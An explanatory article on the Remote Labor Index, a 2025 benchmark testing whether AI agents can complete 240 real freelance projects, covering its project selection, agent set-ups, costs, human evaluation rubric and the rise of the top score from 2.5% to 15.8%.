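# The Remote Labor Index: the October 2025 study in which the best AI agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects

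## What the study asked and what it found

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether artificial intelligence can complete paid freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Two American organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, published it in October 2025. The Washington Post (2026) describes the center as a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI and Scale AI as a startup that supplies AI developers with data. Mantas Mazeika led the research at the center, and Dan Hendrycks, its director, was a senior author. Their team gathered 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, gave the same instructions and files to six AI systems, and asked human evaluators to compare the results with the professionals' work.

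The best of the six agents, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, the best published score had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, achieved by Fable 5, a newer model from the AI company Anthropic.

Some sources give the second figure as 16.1%, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, from early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team could evaluate only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists 15.8%, as does the Center for AI Safety's 29 July statement, *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026).

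### Why the researchers built it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that people use to compare AI models. By 2025 the leading models did very well on many established benchmarks. Some of these are exams, including one of the best known, a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks devised in 2020 to cover 57 subjects from law to physics. Five years later, the top models answered about nine in ten of its questions correctly. Other benchmarks are coding tests, in which a model has to fix a software fault and an automatic check determines whether the fix works.

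It is hard to tell from exam scores like these how well a model can do a job. A model may answer questions about architecture correctly and still be unable to turn a client's scanned plan and site photographs into a drawing that a builder could use. That task requires opening the right files, using design software, noticing its own mistakes and delivering everything the client ordered in a usable format, and an exam tests almost none of these skills.

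Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) compared the new result with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs within a few years (Amodei had spoken of entry-level jobs). Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post that the team wanted to give policymakers a realistic account of what AI systems could do. Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, gave Tech Brew a more technical reason for the study. Liu said researchers usually write test tasks to strain one ability, while real jobs are much more varied.

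In its launch newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the index the first of its kind. That is fair in a narrow sense, because nobody had yet assembled a collection of whole commissions from many trades, each with a price and a finished piece of professional work to compare AI output against. OpenAI researchers had built a test from paid freelance jobs in February 2025, but it covered only software engineering. Another OpenAI test, GDPval, appeared only weeks before the RLI and covered many occupations, but its tasks were shorter, and professionals had modelled them on their own work.

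Freelance work suited this purpose because each job has a clear beginning and end. A client on a platform such as Upwork, where most of the material came from, describes the work in writing, attaches files, agrees a price and pays when the result is acceptable. Much of a salaried employee's work is harder to isolate because it depends on meetings, colleagues and things that nobody has written down. Scale AI argued in its launch post that freelance projects therefore give the clearest view of what AI can do alone.

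### One project and the terms that go with it

In one of the simpler projects, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The written request is the *brief*. It comes with an *input file*, an image containing a photograph of the existing ring and a table of its specifications. The *deliverable* is the work handed over at the end, in this case a 3D model of the altered ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. A professional jewellery designer once did this job, and the researchers kept the designer's work as the *human deliverable*, the standard of comparison.

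A language model by itself only produces text, so it could describe the new ring but not make the model file. An *AI agent* is a model with tools attached. It can read the specification table, write commands for a 3D modelling program, check an image of the result, revise the commands and save the files, continuing until it decides it has finished. Software called the *scaffold* gives the model the brief and a list of tools, carries out its commands, returns the results and ends the session if time or money runs out. An RLI score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The 2026 results came from newer models and better scaffolds with larger budgets, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% does not measure progress in models alone.

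Human evaluators compare the agent's finished files with the professional's. They judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that meet this standard, and both headline figures are automation rates.

The ring also illustrates how good work must be to count as a success. On a similar job in 2025, according to Scale AI, an agent ignored the file it had received and submitted two newly generated pictures of rings that didn't match each other. Fable 5 did far better in 2026. Its ring resembled the professional's, and only a close look shows that the prongs holding the stone are crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the newer scores, still judges that no client would accept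 this ring as finished. Neither attempt adds to the automation rate, so the researchers also compute a relative score to measure this kind of improvement.

### How large a typical project is

The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. Accounts of the study often leave the impression that the agents failed at jobs worth $10,000 that take 100 hours, but only the largest projects were that size.

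The average project cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours. Both figures are much higher than the medians because a few very large commissions pull them up. The most expensive project cost $22,500 and the longest took 450 hours. The prices total $143,991, so the most expensive project accounts for nearly a sixth of the money. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour, which suggests modestly paid work on an open market. This rate is only approximate, since the researchers had prices for 95% of the projects and times for 84%.

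The professionals also reported these figures themselves. Many of the prices are what a client paid, but others are a professional's estimate of a fair price for making the same thing again, so Scale AI is slightly inaccurate in describing the $143,991 as money the freelancers earned. Nobody adjusted the older prices for inflation.

The length of the projects does not explain why the agents failed at most of them. If every project had taken 100 hours, as in the misreading, a success rate of 2.5% would be unsurprising, and AI might already be able to handle ordinary small commissions. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a human, the agents' success rate did not fall as the jobs got longer; if anything, it rose slightly. The agents still could not do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, while current models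 finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

An 11.5-hour job is still long by the standards of AI testing, where many tasks take a person minutes. The typical RLI project is a small commission that a freelancer finishes within two days, and the agents of 2025 failed at nearly all of these too.

### What the percentage counts

The automation rate counts whole projects that an agent finishes without human help. The agents worked from the brief and the files. They were told not to ask questions, and nobody corrected their drafts or told them that a file was missing. The researchers had checked beforehand that each brief and its files contained everything the job required, which made the ban on questions less restrictive. But the agents still couldn't talk to the client, which often helps a human freelancer fix a job that has started badly.

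The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. If an agent builds a good 3D model of the ring but renders it badly, the project fails, just as it would if the agent had delivered an empty folder. A designer who received that model might fix the images in an hour and save most of a day, but the index doesn't record this value because it doesn't test people and agents working together. Scale AI said explicitly that it was testing whether AI could be the freelancer, rather than assist one.

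The same launch post also concluded that the immediate effect of AI would be augmentation, meaning it would help workers more than it replaced them. That may well have been right for 2025, but a low automation rate is poor evidence for it. An agent that fails 97.5% of projects could save freelancers a lot of time or none, and finding out would require watching freelancers use it.

The rate counts every project equally, whatever its price. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, compared with 2.5% of the projects by number. The rate also applies only to the projects in the collection, which excludes most kinds of commercial writing, partly because AI could already do many such jobs. It also excludes work that depends on contact with clients, which is probably difficult for an agent. The 2.5% therefore does not show what proportion of all remote work AI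 could do in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter went somewhat beyond the test when it stated that AI could not automate "most economically valuable work".

The result is even further from being a percentage of jobs in the sense of positions that people hold. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, expect progress on the RLI and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over an entire profession. An architect who draws floor plans, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and answer for the result after the building is up.

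Scale AI wrote that the initial data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. Mazeika was more cautious about the future, telling Tech Brew that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that "things could look very different in five years". Within nine months the best score had grown sixfold, though the best agent still failed about five in six projects.

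## How the 240 projects were chosen

The researchers took most of the projects from Upwork and used its list of job types to represent the range of remote work. The list has 12 broad fields, such as engineering and architecture, divided into 64 categories, such as interior design and chemical engineering.

The Remote Labor Index team decided against using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their activities, because even its most detailed entries are very general. One is "Read materials to determine needed actions", which people do in almost every office job, so a test could include that activity and still cover very little of what clients pay for. O\*NET also describes employees' continuing duties, and the team wanted one-off projects.

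### The exclusion rules

Before buying any projects, the team removed categories of work that would be hard to test fairly. It left out physical work, including local photography, and open-ended contracts that never lead to a finished product. A freelancer had to be able to do the job alone, which ruled out project management, and without talking to the client along the way, which ruled out coaching and customer service. The team also avoided work on a client's live systems, such as testing a company's website for faults, and collecting data from websites that have few visitors or forbid bots.

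Evaluators had to be able to judge a project's result as soon as they saw it. Search engine optimisation, which means moving a website up the search results, fails this condition because nobody can tell on the day of delivery whether it has worked. Evaluators also needed to open every file in a browser-based viewer, so the team left out desktop applications. It excluded mobile apps too.

The researchers excluded most legal categories for privacy reasons, since the files contain personal details. They also excluded content writing and closely related categories because they thought AI could already complete many of those projects, so including them would provide little information. This removed three of Upwork's four writing categories. Editing and proofreading remained eligible but is not in the researchers' list of categories in the final set.

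The writing rule is the hardest to defend, since it excludes work because AI does it well. The researchers excluded only whole categories for this reason, and kept projects in the remaining categories whether or not a model could do them. Applying the rule project by project would have distorted the score far more, because removing every project that current models pass can bring any score close to zero.

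### Buying and cleaning finished work

That left 45 categories, and the team recruited 358 freelancers to supply work they had already done. According to Brand and Burnham, each had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork. The team paid an average of $41 for an old project, and Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, an article on a machine-learning news site, gives a range of $15 to $200. Each freelancer handed over the client's request, its accompanying files and the finished work, and confirmed that they had the right to sell them.

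The first collection contained 550 projects. At $41 each, they would have cost about $22,550 in total, almost the same as the most expensive project in the final set.

Brand and Burnham wonder whether such small payments gave contributors enough reason to supply realistic tasks. This is less of a concern for the Remote Labor Index than for tests in which experts invent the tasks, because the freelancers had already finished the work. Low pay could still have affected the briefs, since a freelancer who receives $41 has little reason to search old messages for every change the client requested. The rights requirement may also have narrowed the collection, because freelancers whose contracts gave all rights to the client could not sell their work again.

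The team then rewrote each brief under three headings: a description of the work, the material provided and the deliverables. It kept the client's wording where it could. To protect clients, it blurred their faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. If a freelancer had sent screenshots or blurry images, the team asked for better copies. It converted files that the viewer could not open, such as Adobe Illustrator drawings, which it turned into layered PDFs. It also often extended the viewer to handle new formats. It dropped projects that neither method could make viewable.

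The researchers also required that the human deliverable complete the job to a standard a reasonable client would accept. Clients had already paid for most of the deliverables, which is good evidence that they met this standard. Freelancers sometimes misread a brief or deliver poor work, but the researchers would have excluded those projects, so this filter sets the professionals' success rate at 100%. The 2.5% figure therefore comes from comparing agents with successful commissions, and the study did not measure how often an ordinary freelancer would have passed.

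To cover rarer kinds of work, the team also looked outside Upwork for finished projects. It bought some and got permission from the creators to link to others. Neurohive reports 207 projects from Upwork freelancers and 40 from elsewhere, which adds up to 247, not 240, and Scale Labs' later description does not include corrected counts.

The final 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The exclusion rules removed 19 categories. Another 22 were eligible but have no projects in the final set, including bookkeeping, financial planning and structural engineering. Presumably the team found too few suitable projects in those categories.

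### Ten public projects and 230 private ones

The researchers published ten of the projects so that other people could see what the agents had to do. The Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* has a folder for each, containing the brief, input files and human deliverable. The other 230 projects are private. If they were public, AI developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model could then reproduce a professional's solution instead of working one out.

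Scale Labs states that it uses only the 230 private projects for the ranking, but the published percentages seem to include the ten public ones too. Manus's 2.5% is six projects out of 240, whereas six out of 230 would be 2.6%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.33% in 2026, which is 20 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that figure. If the public projects do count, a model that had learned all ten from its training data could gain up to 4.2 percentage points, more than the best total score in 2025. The first six agents cannot have benefited from this, because they did their work before the researchers published the files.

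Because the projects are real, they can't be kept entirely secret. Some of the professionals' finished work is online because clients have used it, and agents can browse the web during the test. The team blocks the addresses it knows about, but Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other websites may hold copies. They expect the overall effect to be small.

### The spread of prices and times

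The researchers found that the projects' prices and times both roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A project is therefore about as likely to cost four times the median price as a quarter of it.

| | Median | Mean | Middle two-thirds (estimate) | Largest | Projects with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 3 to 45 hours | 450 hours | 84% |
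| Price | $200 | $632.60 | $44 to $910 | $22,500 | 95% |

The estimated ranges come from the means and medans, assuming a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. For prices this ratio is 3.16, so σ is about 1.52, and about two-thirds of projects would lie within a factor of 4.6 of the median. For times the ratio is 2.51 and the factor is about 3.9. The real data are less smooth because freelancers rounded their figures and fixed prices cluster at round numbers. According to Neurohive, the cheapest project cost $9.

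When professionals reported a range for their price or time, the researchers used the midpoint. One project in twenty has neither a price nor a time, but the researchers kept these because their quality was high. The total of $143,991 leaves out the projects without a price.

Prices and times rise together, which is some evidence that the figures are realistic. The correlation is 0.785 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. Brand and Burnham accept that people may misreport their hours but take this correlation as a sign that the times are fairly sound. The evidence is weak because the same person usually reported both numbers. A freelancer who had forgotten the hours could have worked them out from the price and a usual hourly rate, and the two figures would then agree even if the hours were wrong.

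### Two projects in detail

In one of the public projects, a client wants animations to advertise a new design for wireless earbuds. The client provides five images. Three show the earbuds from the front, back and top, one shows the charging case, and one shows how the replaceable battery works. The freelancer has to use these to make five short video clips, as well as 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The clips should show the soft silicone tips, the stem that comes off to change the battery, the case, and the left and right markings.

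The request is only a few lines long, but the freelancer reported 60 hours of work. Much of that time goes into things the client doesn't mention. The designer has to work out the shape of surfaces that the pictures don't show, build the objects accurately enough for close-ups, and make silicone look different from hard plastic. The earbuds must look the same in every clip. The client lists four features but orders five clips, so the designer has to choose a subject for the fifth. Brand and Burnham, who looked through the public projects, concluded that multimedia work takes people so long because it has many fiddly details.

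Another client wants new furniture layouts for an apartment and a new design for its bathroom. The freelancer starts from a cadastral plan, a drawing from an official property register, which labels each room with a number and an area. The brief gives the use of each numbered room, such as kitchen or hallway. The freelancer also gets photographs, a closer plan of the bathroom and additional measurements. The Center for AI Safety's display of the project shows 12 input files.

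The freelancer must trace the scanned plan as a clean computer drawing, to scale, with the walls, doors and windows aligned. For the bathroom, the client orders three alternative designs with a wall-hung toilet in a fixed position. Each design needs at least three realistic views, one from above, plus a sheet of materials, images of the wall finishes and the 3D files. For the apartment, the client orders six furniture layouts. The freelancer then picks one and develops it into four technical plans, which cover the ceiling and lighting, the electrical points, the floor finishes and the toilet installation.

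This comes to at least 25 separate files, even without the wall finishes and the 3D models. The files also depend on one another, so if the first tracing puts a wall in the wrong place, every furniture layout drawn on it is wrong too. The original plan is metric, but the client wants the layouts in feet and inches. A door between the living room and the veranda appears in one of the extra images of measurements, and an agent that draws well could still fail by overlooking it.

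The apartment project reportedly took 22 hours and was the most expensive of the ten public projects. The earbuds project took nearly three times as long but cost less, so price did not always rise with time.

The two briefs also differ in how much they leave open. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the RLI's instructions as underspecified compared with the detailed ones in OpenAI's GDPval. That description fits the earbuds request but not the apartment brief, in which the client names the file formats and sets a minimum image size of 1,200 pixels. The researchers made sure each brief contained everything the job required, but such a brief can still leave a designer many choices.

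### Does the set represent remote work?

The Remote Labor Index team recruited freelancers in the categories its rules allowed, bought projects they were willing and entitled to sell, and discarded more than half of the first collection. The 240 projects are therefore not a random sample. Scale AI wrote at the launch that freelance projects represent a "true distribution" of complete, self-contained and economically valuable tasks, which is too strong if it means that the 240 projects are a fair sample of such tasks.

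In Neurohive's breakdown, 69% of the projects are visual or audio work: video and animation (13%), 3D modelling (12%), graphic design (11%), game development (10%), audio (10%), architecture (7%) and product design (6%). This mix probably made the test harder, because models have generally been weaker at images, sound and video than at text.

Brand and Burnham attribute this tilt to the requirement that evaluators be able to see or hear the result. It did exclude some software, including desktop applications. But the browser viewer also opens Word documents, PDFs, spreadsheets and source code, so evaluators could still view text. The decision to leave out most writing probably excluded more text than this requirement did.

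That decision could matter a lot, because even a small amount of easy work has a large effect on a score as low as 2.5%. Suppose writing made up a tenth of the set and the best agent passed 80% of it, while still passing 2.5% of everything else. Its total would be 0.9 × 2.5% plus 0.1 × 80%, or about 10%. With half as much writing, it would be about 6%. The 80% is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower.

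The same choice affects how fast AI seems to have improved, though it doesn't change what the agents can do. If Fable 5 also passed 80% of the hypothetical writing projects, its score would rise from 15.8% to about 22%. The best score would then have roughly doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, instead of growing sixfold, as it did on the actual set.

Leaving out client contact and teamwork may instead have raised scores, since agents could find such work harder than a self-contained commission. But this could not have changed the 2025 result much. If a tenth of the set had been such projects and Manus had failed every one, its score would have fallen only from 2.5% to 2.25%. Agents might even have passed some of them, because customer service is among the excluded categories and many companies already use chatbots for part of it. On balance the exclusions probably lowered the 2025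 scores, though nobody knows by how much. Their effect on later scores is harder to judge, because adding hard projects would take more points off a high score than a low one.

To defend their selection, the researchers compared it with real jobs on Upwork. They randomly sampled 60 freelancers, looked at 275 jobs those people had completed, and found that the average time was close to the average in their own set. This answers the suspicion that they picked unusually large commissions to make the agents fail. It is weaker evidence that the score is representative, because the Center for AI Safety later found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the set could match ordinary jobs in length and still contain a harder mix of them.

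The researchers also argue that their projects cover a broader mix of work than earlier tests. They had a language model sort the briefs into software, research and writing, and everything else. The earlier tests fall mostly into the first two categories, while the RLI has much more of the design, audio, video and engineering work that clients also buy. Windfall Trust notes that writing and research make up only a small fraction of freelance work, which makes the lack of writing less serious. But even a small share of writing projects could have doubled the 2025 score, as the calculation above shows.

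Evidence from Upwork is mixed. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that companies still hire many people for video editing, logo design and data entry, which all fall within the RLI's categories. It also lists SEO, which the researchers excluded. Upwork has an interest in reporting strong demand because it earns money when companies hire freelancers, but that would not explain why it names these skills rather than others.

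Another weakness in the comparison of job types is that the researchers estimated the mix on Upwork by applying their three headings to its category names, without counting the jobs in each category. A category with few jobs therefore had the same weight as one with many. The researchers acknowledge that a count by jobs would include more software work. Current models handle some coding well, so a set of projects weighted by number of jobs might well have produced higher scores, especially in 2026.

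## How the AI agents were set up and run

For each project, an agent received the brief and the client's files, did the work in a single session and submitted its own files.

The standard instructions were a few sentences long. The team told the agents to create only the deliverables in the brief, to ask no questions and to look in the inputs folder for further information. To finish, an agent had to send a link to a zip file of all its deliverables. The team also listed the file formats that the evaluators' viewer could open, since an agent might otherwise have failed only because it chose an unusual format.

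An agent could revise its files during the session but could submit them only once, so it had to find its own mistakes before submitting.

### Three set-ups for six agents

Manus and ChatGPT agent are finished products with their own tools, so the researchers could use them much as a customer would. The other four are language models, which the team ran on two scaffolds. Scale AI built one scaffold for controlling a desktop computer. The other was OpenHands, an open-source program for agents that work through typed commands.

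| Agent | Developer | Set-up | What the team added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | Finished product | Standard instructions and list of file formats only |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Finished product | Standard instructions and list of file formats only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Instructions to check its work, and room for a longer working record |
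| GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenHands (reported score); also the computer-use scaffold | Image, speech and video tools in OpenHands |
| Grok 4 | xAI | OpenHands | Image, speech and video tools |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | OpenHands | Image, speech and video tools |

According to its documentation, Manus works on a virtual computer with internet access, file storage and the ability to install software. A user types a request and gets finished files back. The researchers made most of their Manus deliverables in June 2025 and a few in September. Manus, which had the best score, therefore did most of its work before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, and before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

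Manus released a newer version of its agent in the same month as the study. The company said that an average task now took just under four minutes, down from 15 minutes in April, and that quality had improved. Testing the older version probably did not lower Manus's score much, because the new version also scored 2.5% when Scale Labs later added it to its ranking.

ChatGPT agent also works on a virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a visual browser, a text-only browser for simpler searches, and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI designed the agent to collaborate with users, who can interrupt it, correct its course or take over the browser, and it may ask them for details it needs. The researchers' ban on questions ruled all of this out, so they tested the agent under less favourable conditions than OpenAI intended.

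Scale AI's computer-use scaffold gave the model a remote computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The model could request a screenshot, choose a place to click, and get a new screenshot showing the result. It could also type, and it could edit files directly and run commands, as a command-line agent can. By default, the session ended after one hour.

This environment seems to have been somewhat unreliable. A good part of its instructions explained what to do if the inputs folder was missing or the agent didn't have permission to save a file, and the team had written special functions to fix such faults. An agent that ran into them had to spend part of its hour on them instead of the client's job.

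Sonnet 4.5 got extra help in this set-up. The team told it to take screenshots of the files it made, inspect them, check its code for errors, and avoid writing too many notes to files. The team also enabled the scaffold to manage a working record of more than a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Early users of Sonnet 4.5 had recommended these changes. They make the test fairer to Sonnet 4.5, since a skilled user would give similar instructions, but they make its results harder to compare with those of the other models. GPT-5 did not get the instructions to check its work, even when it used the same scaffold.

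The models on OpenHands worked from a command line, with no screen to click on. To draw a floor plan, for example, they would have to write a program that put each wall at the right coordinates in a drawing file. Because many of the projects call for pictures or sound, the team added three tools: OpenAI's gpt-image-1 for making and editing images, OpenAI's tts-1 for speech, and a preview version of Google's Veo 3 for video. The team told the agents to use these tools whenever a job needed them, to read the documentation first, and to wait at least five minutes before stopping an operation that seemed stuck.

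Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on OpenHands because they could not control a computer through its screen. Google's model for that purpose, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, performed poorly in Scale AI's environment because Google had tuned it for web browsers rather than a full desktop.

It is not entirely clear which agents had the media tools. Scale Labs says they all did, but the team added the tools specifically to OpenHands, and its instructions for the computer-use agent do not mention them. If Sonnet 4.5 did not have them, it had to make illustrations by writing code or using a drawing program, or find another service online, while Grok 4 could use an image generator.

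### How an agent would make an advertisement

One project that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed was an advertisement for a tree-care company. The client wanted an animation of about 60 seconds in a simple, flat style, with bold lettering and smooth transitions. According to the Center for AI Safety, the only input file was a recorded voice-over, which the animation had to match.

A command-line agent would normally start such a job by listing the files in the inputs folder and measuring the length of the recording. It could install a program to transcribe the speech, then use the transcript to find when the speaker changes subject. It would then have to make the pictures, either by generating video clips with Veo or by writing a program that draws the trees, workers and lettering frame by frame. It would join the pictures and the sound with one more command. The agent would save the video in the output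 folder, leave any working files elsewhere, and end the session.

A computer-use agent could do all of this too, or it could open a video editor and arrange the clips on a timeline with the mouse, as many people would. Using the mouse is slow for a model, which may need a new screenshot after every click. Dragging one clip into place can take several steps, and a small error in the pointer's position can move the wrong clip.

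In either case, the agent decides when the video is good enough. It may miss a misspelled word or a scene that starts two seconds late unless it extracts frames and compares them with the recording.

### What the runs cost

Producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, and no run cost more than $30, which Scale Labs describes as the maximum budget for each task. At the average cost, one agent could attempt all 240 projects for about $560, less than the average price of a single project.

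The average run used less than 8% of its spending limit, so most runs did not stop for lack of money. Agents usually stopped because they had finished, wrongly believed they had, or ran out of time. Raising the limit would therefore have changed little unless the team also made the agents keep working, for example by having them check and redo poor work.

Generating video was expensive. Each video was eight seconds long, according to Google Cloud's documentation for the preview version of Veo 3. *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025) lists a price of $0.75 per second with sound, or $6 per clip. An agent that made the whole tree-care advertisement this way would have needed eight clips, costing $48. It could have left out the sound, since the client supplied a voice-over, but the total would still have been $32 at the silent rate of $0.50 per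 second.

In September, Google cut Veo 3's price to $0.40 per second with sound and $0.20 without, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025). At those rates, the same eight clips would have cost $25.60 or $12.80, within the ceiling but with limited room for second attempts.

Even at the lower price, one clip with sound cost more than the average deliverable, so either the agents rarely used Veo or the $2.34 average leaves out some tool charges. The short clips may also explain why one agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had ordered eight minutes. Eight minutes would have taken 60 clips, which would have cost $360 before the price cut. An agent could have avoided that cost by programming the animation, but this takes much more work than requesting a clip.

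### GPT-5 with and without a screen

GPT-5 was the only model the researchers ran on both scaffolds. Its automation rate was 1.7% with OpenHands and 0.8% with the computer-use scaffold. The researchers took this as a sign that current models could not yet make full use of a computer's screen and mouse.

The percentages correspond to four of the 240 projects for the command-line agent and two for the computer-use agent. A difference of two projects is very weak evidence that one set-up is better. If the six successes were on different projects, and each was equally likely to come from either set-up, a split at least as uneven as four to two would happen about 69% of the time. If the command-line agent also completed the computer-use agent's two projects, the runs would differ on only two projects, and one set-up would complete both of those by chance half the time.

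Other measures show an even smaller gap. The command-line agent's four successful projects were worth $1,180 and the computer-use agent's two were worth $858, so the computer-use agent earned nearly three-quarters as much with half as many successes. The researchers also calculated Elo scores, which are relative ratings based on side-by-side comparisons of the agents' work. The command-line agent scored 436.7 and the computer-use agent 431.6. On the scale they used, a lead of about five points means that evaluators would prefer the command-line agent's work in roughly 50.7% of comparisons.

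The two setups also differed in more than the method of control. GPT-5 had tools for images, speech and video in OpenHands but may not have had them on the computer-use scaffold, and the instructions were different. Even a large gap in results could therefore have come from access to the image generator rather than from difficulty using a mouse.

The team reported the better of GPT-5's two results. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do, and Scale Labs also ranks each agent by its best score. But Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 were each run with only one scaffold, so GPT-5 had an extra chance at a high score. With its computer-use result alone, GPT-5 would have tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for last place.

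### Did the set-ups hold the agents back?

Brand and Burnham suspect that the first round of tests understated what the models could do, a problem called *under-elicitation*. They object that agents had only one hour and that the machines had little relevant software installed. An agent that needed a 3D modelling program might have had to spend part of that hour finding and installing one.

The one-hour time limit could matter a great deal in 3D work, because the computer has to calculate every frame of a video. One project required five short clips of wireless earbuds. If each clip lasted ten seconds at 24 frames per second, the computer would have to produce 1,200 images. An agent that spent the whole hour on this would have three seconds per image and no time to build the earbuds or correct a mistake, while a human designer can leave the computer running overnight.

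An hour is less of a constraint for other jobs. A model can write a page of code or text in about a minute, and many runs were probably short, since the average cost was low. More time would not have helped an agent that stopped after ten minutes and submitted an unfinished drawing as finished work.

Brand and Burnham also criticise the choice of programs. Adobe Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so a computer-use agent had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable. This probably made some projects harder, especially those with files in a commercial program's own format, but it does not explain most of the failures. The team's machines still ran Linux with GIMP and FreeCAD in 2026, when Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

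They complain that OpenHands pushed models towards the media tools the team had chosen. A model that relied on Veo for a video was limited by Veo's weaknesses, including trouble rendering text accurately. The tree-care client had asked for bold typography, so Veo was a poor choice even if the model's plan for the advertisement was good. But video and animation make up only about 13% of the projects, and a better video generator would not have helped with a floor plan or a piece of music.

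Most of these criticisms concern the team's two scaffolds, but Manus, which got the highest score, used neither. It ran on its own virtual computer with software its developer had built for it, so its 2.5% score does not depend on Scale AI's one-hour limit or on what the team had installed. Under-elicitation matters more for the other scores, because Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 might have beaten Manus with better tools.

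Manus might have done better with more detailed instructions or a person to send back poor drafts. Its score is still a useful guide to what a business owner in 2025 could expect after giving it a freelancer's brief. Finding out the most that the best models of 2025 could achieve would require a test with stronger scaffolds and more time.

The Remote Labor Index team told Brand and Burnham that it had since significantly upgraded its scaffolds, preinstalling more software and setting a much longer time limit. It used the upgraded scaffolds to test Opus 4.5, a newer Anthropic model, which completed nine projects, or 3.75%. Sonnet 4.5 had completed five on the old scaffold.

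A stronger model and a better scaffold together added only four projects. This is fairly good evidence that the agents would not have completed many more without the hour limit and with the missing software. It is not conclusive, because the upgraded scaffold could still have been poor, and the team later changed it much further, allowing up to 24 hours and $50 or more per project by July 2026. A cleaner test would be to rerun Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 in the newer set-up, with the same projects and standard for success, but Scale Labs' ranking still lists both models with their 2025 scores.

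## How people judged whether the work was acceptable

Human evaluators compared the agent's files with the professional's work and decided whether the project counted as a success. In the paper that introduced the index, Mazeika and colleagues describe the evaluators as trained workers and subject experts, while Scale Labs calls them all trained experts. Neither source gives the number of evaluators or their professions, so it isn't clear whether, for example, an architect judged the floor plans.

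### One judgement from start to finish

In the engagement ring project, the evaluator first reads the brief, then opens the jewellery designer's 3D model and pictures to see what a finished job looks like. The evaluator opens the agent's folder only after that.

Evaluators do all of this in the team's browser-based viewer, where they can turn a 3D model around, play a video or try out a game without installing anything. The viewer has limited support for some features, such as complex layer effects in Photoshop files. For fewer than 20 projects, it also shows a short note with special guidance, such as to ignore features the professional added that were not in the brief.

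The evaluator then chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the standard for a 2, and its overall quality is better than the professional's.

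Both a 2 and a 3 count towards the automation rate.

The instructions told evaluators to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, so some ratings take very little time. An evaluator could give a 1 almost at once to the two mismatched rings that Scale AI described. Fable 5's ring takes longer to judge because its crude prongs are easy to miss.

Finally, the evaluator writes a reason for the rating. Other evaluators judge the same files independently, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues report three evaluations in their main text but "2 to 3" in a caption, so a third evaluator may have judged the files only when the first two disagreed. They used a third evaluator this way when they compared one agent's work directly with another's.

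### What a reasonable client would accept

The evaluators had to judge the work as a reasonable client would and set their own taste aside. An evaluator who dislikes rose gold, for example, should not reject a good rose-gold ring.

The professional's work sets the standard of quality, so if it has small flaws or lacks something unimportant, the evaluator must forgive similar faults in the agent's work. The training materials call this the "zone of acceptable error". For example, if the jewellery designer's yellow-gold picture was slightly blurred and the client paid for it anyway, the evaluator could not reject an agent's picture for the same blur. Without this rule, the agents would have faced a stricter standard than the freelancers did.

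The scale is less clear about work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still good enough to accept. Such work falls short of a 2, which requires satisfying the brief as well as the professional did, but a 1 is supposed to mean that a client would refuse it. A strict evaluator and a lenient one could follow the same instructions and give it different scores.

The instructions left price out of the decision, although many clients would accept a slightly worse picture if it cost a few dollars instead of $200. The automation rate therefore measures only whether an agent can replace the freelancer at about the same quality.

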